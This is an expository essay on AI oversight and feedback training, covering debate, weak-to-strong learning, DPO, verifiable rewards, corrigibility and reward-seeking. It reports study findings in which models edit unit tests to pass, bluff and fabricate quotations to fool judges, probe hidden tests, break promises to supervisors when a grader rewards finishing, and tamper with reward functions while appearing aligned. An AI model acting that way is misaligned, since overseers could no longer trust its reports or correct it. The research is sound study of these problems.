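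Elasky and colleagues may have found part of the reason. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model that could see the full problem judged. Debate helped in three pairs, mainly by reducing the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge, though this makes sense because a critic can't pass on knowledge it doesn't have.

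Human judges have also had mixed results with debates they could not check against a text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, arranging for about half to start with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The gain is large, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

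Style can also affect the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a misleading emphasis on early information. These tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers used only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI model, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, though debaters trained to win might have a larger one.

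### Training with a critic

Most of these experiments tested finished models, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on competition mathematics. The model wrote a solution, a copy of the model wrote a short criticism, and a weaker judge, which stayed fixed during training, decided whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was its share of the judge's votes, and the critic got the rest.

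Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its accuracy was falling while its reward rose. With the critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before and the solver kept its gains. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the solver trained without it and that model.

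On its own, the weaker judge solved only 66.7% of the problems. It could still help train a much better solver, because it only had to recognise a correct answer after others had worked it out and criticised it.

But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long criticisms, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, the critic bluffed and made up quotations. Telling it to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws made no difference in the end, because its reward came from making the solver lose. The researchers expect critics to learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

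In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between overseer and system. They treated the two as opponents in a game and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points lower can expect to score about 9%. They then considered a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated a success rate of 52% for debate, 14% for the bluffing game Mafia, 10% for spotting sabotaged code and 9% for a war game. All four rates fell for larger gaps. None of the games tested whether the overseer had good values.

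### Learning more than the teacher knows

In weak-to-strong training, the overseer gets no help at all. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small language model stand in for a human overseer and a large one for a future AI. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to see what it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

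(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 81% and the perfectly supervised copy 90%, the student has recovered 21 of the 30 points between the teacher and the copy, or 70%. A student that only imitated its teacher would also score 60% and recover none of those points.

On language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher came close to GPT-3.5's performance. The researchers achieved this by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for keeping its confident answers when they disagreed with the teacher's labels. The results were much worse for reward modelling, in which the student predicted which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. Students trained in the ordinary way usually recovered about 10% of the gap on this task, and almost never more than 20%.

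The 2026 debate experiment allows a similar calculation, with the judge as the teacher. The solver trained without a critic recovered about 56% of the gap at its best, measured from the judge's own 66.7%, and the one trained with a critic recovered about 76%. The training differs in that the judge responds to the student's own attempts, and mathematics is a favourable subject. The reward modelling result, which is closer to the question of values, is the weakest of these results.

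A student can outdo its teacher because some mistakes are hard to learn. If a teacher labels statements as true or false and makes random errors 20% of the time, a student that already has a good idea of what is true will find that the truth matches 80% of the labels and that no other simple rule matches more. Systematic errors, such as calling every confident statement true, can teach the student the wrong rule, as with the rater who always picked the longer answer. The overseer can therefore make mistakes, as long as they don't form a pattern that is easier to learn than the standard it is trying to teach.

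This explanation depends on what the strong model had learned beforehand, which two theoretical papers from 2026 study. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses the effect as drawing out features that the strong model already has, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examines the role of pretraining.

### Facts move more easily than standards

In recursive reward modelling and the theory of debate, the AI largely handles facts and search while the overseer supplies the standard of judgement. The councillors still weigh commuting times against isolated villages, and the debate theorems still rely on a human oracle.

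In practice, whoever selects the facts can influence the judgement. A councillor may reach a different verdict depending on whether they hear about the commute or the villages first. Debaters can also change what the question means. Kenton and colleagues (2024) examined 12 errors their strongest judge made on questions designed to test truthfulness. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had found a reading that made the wrong answer look right. Words such as "fair" and "harmful" are at least as open to this kind of reinterpretation.

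Weak-to-strong training doesn't fit the description, because a student that overrules a label is applying its own estimate of what the overseer meant. This helps when the overseer has made an arithmetic mistake, but the student may also "correct" a preference that is sincere and merely unusual. The labels alone don't show whether the student has fixed a mistake or overridden a preference.

The standard can also come from a third party. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a weak monitor that knows how a stronger AI's goals differ from its designer's but may have biased goals of its own. The monitor chooses the strong AI's rewards from a menu written by the designer. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the right menu leads the strong AI to do exactly what the designer wants, even if the designer doesn't know the monitor's bias. The monitor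 can do without a model of the designer's values only because the designer has built the goal into the menu. In the paper's example, that goal is a short formula, the squared distance between an action and the true state of the world.

Nearly all the experiments used questions with known answers, often by design. Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the same answer. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues left business ethics out of a general-knowledge test because it lacked clear answers. They warned in a 2026 paper that persuasive or flattering arguments may be harder to detect where no objective truth exists. The results are still relevant to disputes over values, because many of these disputes involve facts. If a debate can't help a judge notice a missing step in a proof, it probably won't help one notice a side effect of a new law.

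They can't show what should happen when the facts are settled and people still disagree. In the earlier example of comments on a short story, Ana wanted frank criticism and Chloe wanted gentle criticism. If each of them judged a perfect debate, they could still reach different verdicts, and there would be no correct label to score either verdict against. Researchers could instead compare a person's verdict after a ten-minute debate with their verdict after a week of study. That would measure how well the first verdict predicts the person's considered judgement, but not whether that judgement is good.

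One reply is that strong models may already represent the intended standard, so an overseer only has to point to it. The nine sentences about the good of humanity that served as a constitution seemed to work this way. If a model had a million equally plausible standards, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no labels could in principle pick out one of them. Burns and colleagues found some support for this in reward modelling, where students did better if they first trained on the text of the comparisons without labels. But they caution that their models had been trained on a great deal of human writing about the tasks, and there may be less of it about tasks that no human can do.

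Training a system to follow one standard is hardest when another standard nearly coincides with it. "What is good for people" and "what the overseer would approve of" differ only where the overseer is mistaken, and there the overseer's labels follow the second standard. To teach the first, developers need some labels from cases where the overseer was wrong at first and found out later, for instance by waiting for the consequences or by checking an answer slowly. Where people disagree about values, the slow check would be further reflection by the people concerned, who might still disagree.

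## Can feedback training do without an evaluator that models values?

Debates and AI assistants can take over much of the fact-finding, but a person still has to supply the standard for judging. Several ideas aim to remove that requirement too. Developers could train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model, or have an ordinary program do the scoring. They could also try to build a system that accepts correction even if its values are wrong. Another idea is that a reward may not need to describe values at all.

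### Training without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a policy on raters' comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method, known as DPO, with making training much simpler and more stable.

The derivation starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential of its score. Work on DPO writes β for the weight on the penalty (the τ of the earlier formulas). For a prompt x and an answer y,

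P_new(y|x) = P_old(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives the formula that Christian and colleagues used to compare Gemma and Llama, with its constant written out:

r(x, y) = β · log( P_new(y|x) / P_old(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Any trained policy therefore defines an implicit reward, the one for which that policy would be the best possible. The last term takes a lot of computation, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could give. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. DPO puts β times the log ratio into that formula in place of the reward model's score, then adjusts the policy to make the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices.

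In the example about South Africa's president, the starting model split evenly between two answers. Suppose that β is 1 and that DPO has raised the Ramaphosa answer to 69% and lowered the Zuma answer to 31%. The log ratio of the new probability to the old one is log(0.69/0.5) = 0.32 for Ramaphosa and log(0.31/0.5) = −0.48 for Zuma. The difference is 0.8, which matches the gap between the separate reward model's scores. Anyone who has both the starting model and the DPO-trained model can recover that gap.

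Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, this approach doesn't limit which preferences DPO can represent. Every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry formula has an equivalent that is β times the log ratio of two language models' probabilities. Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. DPO stores the information about preferences in the difference between the two language models instead of in a reward model's parameters.

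In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than standard RLHF did, and it did at least as well on summaries and short dialogues. Feedback training can therefore work without a separate reward model. But DPO learns from the same labels as RLHF and also assumes that raters' mistakes are random. A rater who always picks the longer answer will teach a DPO policy to write long answers.

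Basic DPO also removes the outer loop of fresh labels, since raters compare answers from the starting model and never see what the policy writes later. Wang and colleagues therefore count DPO among the methods that can push a policy into an evaluator's blind spots. With DPO, the value target has to come from the raters' choices and whatever the starting model already contains, and the policy's own parameters have to store it. Wentworth's theorem about stored information would then apply to the policy.

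### Rewards from a program

Some outcomes are easy for a program to check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares a mathematical answer with an answer key, or runs code against unit tests, which check that the code gives the right output for particular inputs. The program can be very simple. For example, it can grade answers to "How many primes are there below one million?" by checking whether they equal 78,498, which requires no model of human values or of prime numbers.

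An answer key can be this simple because every answer is either right or wrong, and the stored number separates the two. Code is already harder to check. Suppose the tests for a sorting function use three lists. A program that stores the three sorted lists and returns the matching one passes, although it can't sort anything else. Random tests would expose that trick but could miss a rarer fault. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 100 random tests.

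A policy can also pass the tests by changing them. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, trained versions of two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks with unit tests. According to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the training rewarded any solution that passed, with no supervision of how the model got there. Both models learned to make the tests pass by editing the test files instead of solving the problems.

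A developer could prevent this exploit by putting the test files where the policy can't access them. But somebody has to think of the exploit first, and hiding the tests isn't always enough. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests.

Even an incorruptible checker misses faults it wasn't built to check for. Wang and colleagues point out that checking programs usually reward the final answer and ignore the steps, so a policy can guess the answer and invent the reasoning. This is harmless if the user wants only the answer, but a student who wants to learn the method gets a false explanation. Similarly, a test that checks only a program's output would pass one that sorts every list correctly but also deletes the user's files.

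The value target in RLVR therefore comes from the people who choose the tasks and who write and protect the checks. This can take them little work for a task like counting primes. For comments on a short story, they would need a program that recognises good criticism, and nobody knows how to write one without a learned evaluator.

### Training a system to accept correction

Another option is to accept a system that has some wrong values but lets people fix them, which researchers call corrigible. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, made an influential case for this approach in an essay that year. By his broad definition, a corrigible system helps its overseers find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

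Christiano imagines a system that serves its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference to stay in control. Part of the case for this target is that it is simpler than the whole of human values, and such preferences should be comparatively easy to infer. A travel assistant might be wrong about whether its user prefers trains to planes and still have ample evidence that the user doesn't want it to hide bookings.

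Training for corrigibility may also work when the result is imperfect at first. Christiano argues that corrigibility has "a broad basin of attraction", meaning that a system that starts out roughly corrigible will tend to become more so. If the assistant is open about most of its mistakes, its overseers can use what they learn to correct the rest, including any remaining tendency to conceal things. For example, if it conceals 8% of its mistakes and each round of correction halves that share, it will conceal 1% after three rounds. A system trained to pursue slightly wrong values has no comparable way to improve.

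The arithmetic assumes that overseers can find the concealed mistakes. If they see only the mistakes the assistant reports, its tendency to conceal could stay at 8% however many rounds they run. Raters may even reward concealment, as in the example of the agent that hid error messages. So much depends on whether a partly corrigible system is open about its failures to be corrigible. Christiano's argument makes this openness plausible but doesn't prove it.

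An older objection is that most goals give a system a reason to resist correction, because a system that has been switched off can't achieve them. Nate Soares and colleagues found in a 2015 paper on corrigibility that none of the solutions they examined met all their requirements. For example, an agent that is exactly indifferent to being switched off has no reason to keep the switch working. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote that paper, has since argued that corrigibility goes against the nature of goal-directed reasoning. Christiano, however, has in mind a system that serves its overseer's current wishes instead of pursuing a fixed long-term goal. The disagreement is partly about whether training can produce such a system and keep it that way as it becomes more capable.

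Corrigibility also requires some knowledge of human values. A system that informs its overseers has to select what to tell them, and one that avoids manipulating them has to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion. The assistants advising on bus routes needed some of this knowledge to mention the isolated villages. They probably needed less than they would to choose the routes themselves, but they needed more than it takes to follow a rule about off-switches.

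Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put part of the case for deference into mathematics in the off-switch game, which they published in 2017. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know. It can act, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person knows U and allows the action only when U is positive, then

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

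where E means the average over the robot's uncertainty. Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, and this reason comes from its uncertainty about what the person wants.

The result changes if the person makes mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the action is worth 10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and that the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Then

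value of acting = 20p − 10

value of waiting = 10(p − e)

Waiting is better than acting only when 1 − p is greater than e, that is, when the robot is more likely to be wrong about the action than the person is. If the robot is 70% sure the action is good and the person errs 16% of the time, the rough estimate for InstructGPT's raters, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 5.4. If the robot becomes 90% sure, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 7.4, so acting is better than letting the person decide.

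That would be the right outcome if the robot's confidence were justified. But a robot that is mistaken about the person's values may be just as confident, and then it ignores the switch in exactly the cases people installed it for. The game also assumes that the robot tries to maximise the person's payoff, that the person can tell what the action will do, and that the robot has a correct idea of how the person's decisions relate to their interests. A later version drops the assumption that both sides see everything, and there even a robot that serves a perfectly rational person sometimes does better by not letting the person decide.

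In a corrigible system, the person who can stop the system has to supply the values it should follow. This can be much easier than specifying everything in advance, because the person judges only the cases that come up. They can also change their mind. But the person has to recognise a bad action when it happens. The robot also faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it must decide whether an order to stop expresses the person's values or a mistake.

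### Reward as a way of shaping behaviour

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) treats reward as a mechanism that changes an agent, and argues that it is a mistake to think of it as a description of what is good. In the common training algorithms the essay considers, a reward makes the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". What the agent ends up pursuing depends on which grooves form, and these need not contain any idea of reward.

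In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins then, so pressing the button strengthens whatever computations lead from seeing rubbish to picking it up. The robot might later learn that the button exists and that pressing it produces reward, but training has never strengthened a tendency to go after the button. A robot that already steers towards clean rooms would have a reason to avoid pressing it, since the resulting changes to its network could make it less interested in cleaning.

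Turner argues that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, so selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people treat that as their aim in life.

If Turner is right, a reward signal could work without modelling values, because it only has to strengthen the right dispositions, much as a parent can raise a kind child without a theory of kindness. A simple reward might even teach a policy more than the reward itself specifies if the policy already has suitable concepts from pretraining, as seemed to happen with the single principle about the good of humanity.

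The argument doesn't make the evaluator's errors harmless, however. If a reward model gives high scores to flattery, training strengthens flattery, whether or not the policy represents the score. Turner's claim about what a trained system will care about doesn't rule out overoptimisation, which requires only that the scores change behaviour. The proposal also adds a task for developers, who would have to predict which dispositions a given pattern of rewards will produce.

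Those dispositions may not last if learning continues without the evaluator. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) trained simulated agents on a 5-by-5 grid, where a "caregiver" rewarded them for reaching a green square and each step forward carried a small penalty. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. An ordinary agent that went on learning soon stopped going to the square. Another agent, which had also learned to predict the caregiver's rewards, kept reaching the square by rewarding itself according to those predictions. With a predictor trained on only a twelfth of the data, the agent's reward to itself rose while it went round in loops and reached the square less often.

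The simulated world was very small, and developers can stop training a policy once it behaves well. But if a system keeps learning after its raters have gone, something must still represent the standard. In the simulation, a reward model did this, and it had the usual weakness of reward models.

### What later training did to o3

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran an experiment that bears on Turner's view. They tested whether a model does what users and developers want or what it expects its grader (their word for an evaluator) to reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

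They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. None of the documents described how an AI behaves. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks, and measured

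grader gap = share of double quotes in the first copy − share in the second

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows users. The two parties needed opposite preferences because, in earlier trials with only one party, models tended to infer that everyone else shared that party's preference.

The researchers applied this test to four checkpoints (saved stages) of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They used three questions of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints in all three comparisons. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so later checkpoints had not simply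 become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to authority in general.

Another version of the experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but its task then turned out to require that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, it was the reverse.

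| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before it had seen any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. The documents about a grader that wants finished tasks changed this little, but the documents about a grader that wants honesty made the model keep its promise. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

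The researchers also tested the method on models whose leanings they knew. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which party each of three models had been trained to please, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Redwood's two test-editing models had larger grader gaps than the original models. On one matter of style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

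The o3 result is evidence against a strong version of Turner's view, on which a policy learns to do the rewarded tasks and never needs a concept of the grader. The o3 policy had such a concept, and its behavior came to depend on it. Højmark and colleagues' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives a striking, though selected, example. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

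Turner had allowed for something like this. The 2022 essay notes that it doesn't analyse models that have already learned from text, and that broad training might strengthen reward-related thinking across many tasks at once. If there are 1,000 kinds of task, working out what the grader rewards could help with all of them, and so be strengthened far more often than a habit that helps with only one. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* likewise predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the follow-up post *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner accepts that language models start reinforcement learning with a concept of reward that training could strengthen, and drops an earlier argument that assumed otherwise.

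But the experiment doesn't show that o3 wanted reward for its own sake. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. The promise test is some evidence of this, because the late checkpoint usually left the task unfinished when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. But the researchers suspect that the documents also made honesty more prominent in general, and the model may have wanted to please the grader as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly, to include any model whose beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour for any reason, even to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible, and the o3 data aren't enough to distinguish between them.

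Evidence on the narrower question is mixed. Turner's follow-up cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments they knew to be exploitable. The model became willing to tamper with its reward function, yet appeared aligned in tests without an obvious grader.

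The o3 finding also comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* did not broadly check whether the invented documents changed the models in other ways. A commenter on the paper's forum version suggests that safety training might have made a difference, but notes that gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader despite having had safety training.

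Developers who hope to shape good behaviour through reward without describing it face the risk that the policy may treat the reward as a description anyway. If training produces a settled habit of honesty, the grader's faults stop mattering once training ends. But if the policy learns to work out what the grader rewards, those faults continue to affect what it does wherever it expects to be graded, and its behaviour elsewhere is hard to predict. On Turner's account, the value target comes from the developers, who decide what to reinforce, and from the concepts the policy brings from pretraining. For a policy like the late o3 checkpoint, it also comes from the grader, or at least from the policy's model of the grader.

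## Does the complexity of human values return inside the feedback system?

If a policy learns to infer what its grader rewards, anything the grader leaves out can also be missing from the policy's behaviour, so it matters how much of human values the grader has to contain. The claim that the complexity of human values returns inside the grader, whose best-known illustration involves a time machine, predates language models trained on feedback.

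### A wish machine with a regret button

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines the Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also favour some outcomes over others by giving each its own chance of a reset. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin ends up tails 99 times in 100. The device understands nothing about its user and makes the specified outcome more probable by any route that physics allows.

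In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their mother is inside. They show the device a photo of her and tell it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If the user forbids explosions, the mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

The Outcome Pump also has an emergency Regret Button. The device treats a press as a terrible outcome, so it avoids almost every future in which the user is upset enough to press it. The button is a kind of feedback, and with it the user only has to recognise a disaster when it happens, not list disasters in advance. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button.

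Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 equally likely futures in which the mother gets far enough away. In 10 of them, a firefighter carries her out. In 900, an explosion throws her out and the user presses the button. In the remaining 90, the explosion also kills the user.

| | Rescue by firefighter | Explosion, user survives | Explosion, user dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the button | 1% | 90% | 9% |
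| With the button | 10% | Almost 0% | 90% |

The button makes a rescue ten times as likely, but it also makes the user's death ten times as likely, because it removes the futures that contain a press and a dead user can't press anything. It also does nothing about harm that the user never discovers. The factory worker who held the thermometer under the cold tap controlled a reading in much the same way. Unlike the Outcome Pump, which treats a press only as an event to avoid, the robot in the off-switch game treats a person's decision as evidence of what they want.

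Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The user wants their mother to be alive, but also healthy and not traumatised. They would accept the family dog's death to save her, but not a neighbour's. Nobody can predict which of these judgements a particular way of saving her will require. A brain is finite, so a finite description could cover every judgement a person would make, but it might still be very long.

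The essay's Outcome Pump is an extremely powerful optimiser with no common sense. It starts from every physical possibility, whereas a policy starts from the answers a language model would give, and the KL penalty keeps it near them. If asked how to get someone out of a burning building, such a model will usually suggest calling the fire brigade. Yudkowsky himself separates genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" from those for which no wish is safe.

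### Three versions of the claim

Applied to feedback training, the idea that complexity returns could mean any of three things:

- The evaluator must hold the whole value target.
- The evaluator must separate good outputs from bad ones among those the policy can reach.
- The value target must exist somewhere, and the training process must be able to point to it.

A feedback system does not always need to contain a full model of what it is training for. A program that checks a count of prime numbers only has to store the correct count, and 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

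The claim about reachable outputs is nearly a tautology, like the condition for an adequate partition, but people can still disagree about how wide a range of outputs a policy can reach. An evaluator for a system that only writes haiku needs some taste in poetry and a sense of what is offensive, while one for a system that runs a hospital needs to account for pain, privacy, fairness, staff exhaustion and the wishes of the dying.

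Yudkowsky argues that the more a system can do, the more of a person's values will matter to some outcome it can reach. Even an evaluator that only has to judge reachable outcomes will therefore eventually need to account for nearly all of those values. Theorems by Skalse and colleagues and by Marklund and colleagues support this for strong optimisation against a fixed proxy. Fresh labels reduce how much of a person's values the evaluator has to account for.

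The claim about pointing allows the evaluator to be small if something else holds the content. The nine sentences about the good of humanity worked this way, with a language model supplying the rest. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the complexity of values depends on who is listening, and that the essay assumes a strange listener. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, K,

K(values) ≤ K(language model) + K(values | language model) + a constant

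The middle term on the right is the length of the shortest program that produces the values given the language model as input. That program could be very short, perhaps no longer than a page of principles, even if K(values) is huge. The complexity would then be in the model's billions of parameters, where developers don't have to write it down but can't easily inspect it.

### What raters teach by mistake

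In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky argued that human raters make regular, predictable errors. A system that learns faithfully from their labels will learn these errors along with the values, since both help it predict the next label.

We can estimate when an error is worth learning. Suppose there are 10,000 labels and raters choose at random against their usual judgement 16% of the time. On 2% of the pairs they also share a mistake, such as preferring a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth, so the worse answer wins 84% of the time. Compared with a reward model that represents only the raters' values, one that also represents the mistake saves, for each affected pair, an average of

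(1 − 2e) · log₂( (1 − e)/e ) ≈ 1.63 bits, where e = 0.16

That adds up to about 325 bits over the 200 affected pairs. A learner that prefers the shortest overall explanation of the labels will include the mistake if describing it takes fewer than 325 bits, or about 40 characters. With a million labels, the limit rises to about 4 kilobytes, so a good learner copies subtler mistakes as it gets more labels from the same raters.

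This makes it harder to use labels to pick out a concept of what is good that the language model already contains, because the labels match what raters approve of more closely than they match what is good.

Yudkowsky also argued in his list that contact with reality corrects a system's false beliefs but not its wrong values. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, later expanded on this. He argued that a fault in reasoning that makes a system bad at economics will probably make it bad at biology too, so it shows up in many tasks, whereas a system that cares less about human welfare needn't be any worse at astrophysics. Developers can give a system good reasoning habits and let it work out the state of the world economy by itself, but no comparable shortcut would make it value a particular state of the economy. Bensinger thinks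 the complexity of human values makes the wrong preferences harder to avoid, but that it isn't the only difficulty.

A commenter replied that training penalises whatever developers choose to penalise. If half of the training examples reward decent behaviour, training penalises bad preferences as much as false beliefs. The corrections also become more detailed over time. For example, if a system has learned never to lie, training will penalise it for telling the truth to Nazis, and it will learn the exception.

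Bensinger answered with an example in which developers want a system to fill the universe with diamonds. The system's actual goal is to calculate digits of pi, but it believes that making diamonds will help. It behaves just like a system with the intended goal, so training wouldn't correct the goal it has. Getting better at some Atari games tends to help with others, but learning to like carbon wouldn't push the system towards liking diamonds.

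The commenter's reply works only where the evaluator notices the bad behaviour. Observations of the planets will contradict a false theory of their orbits even if every astronomer believes it, but the evaluator may be the only check on a wrong value, so its ability to distinguish between the outputs the policy can reach matters more. Holding the entire value target is also not enough to instil it. As in the pi example, an evaluator that held the target but saw only the system's behaviour would still give full marks to a system with the wrong goal.

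### Have language models already supplied the standard?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that language models have made it easier to specify human values. Researchers at MIRI had described a "value identification problem", the problem of telling an advanced system which outcomes are valuable. A system that merely understood human values might not solve it, because it could lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 answers openly, and when a developer describes an outcome and asks whether it is good, it usually gives the answer an ordinary person would. Barnett expected later models to serve as a "human value function" about as good as a human.

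Barnett's case is partly historical. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he presented Mickey Mouse's magic broom, which fills a cauldron until the room floods, as a fairly realistic picture of what AI might do. Barnett doubted that near-future systems would fail so badly at such tasks, and offered to bet that they would tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. Bensinger has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to become so good with language so early.

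Later evidence mostly supports Barnett on everyday questions. In OpenAI's comparison, a model applying written rules agreed with the public's rankings at least as often as raters usually agree with one another. That model had already learned from human raters, but this is consistent with Barnett's argument because he was also describing a finished assistant.

An evaluator used in training has to judge harder cases, because the algorithm favours outputs that the evaluator overrates, even if they were rare at first. Soares made a related objection in the discussion of Barnett's post, arguing that ordinary people can't single out concepts that would be safe to optimise hard. If they can't, a model that judges only as well as they do can't either. Others asked what such a model adds, since plenty of people can already reason about morality that well.

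Barnett thinks demanding more than human-level judgement is unreasonable and inconsistent with Yudkowsky's essay. The essay describes the missing content as "all the judgments you would make", and a person's brain already contains those. Some of the disagreement is about what "human values" means. It can mean what people say when asked, which GPT-4 can largely reproduce, or what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky calls a version of the second "coherent extrapolated volition", and an AI model could not learn it just by copying ordinary answers. Barnett treats it as an ideal to hope for, and points out that Yudkowsky's minimum in 2022 was an AI that does not kill everyone.

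Barnett's case is strongest on the claim about pointing, because developers can now consult a standard that resembles the ordinary human one. His evidence gives less support to the claim that the model can tell good outputs from bad ones across everything a strong policy can produce, since the bad outputs that survive training will tend to be the ones an ordinary judge approves.

### Knowing the values and acting on them

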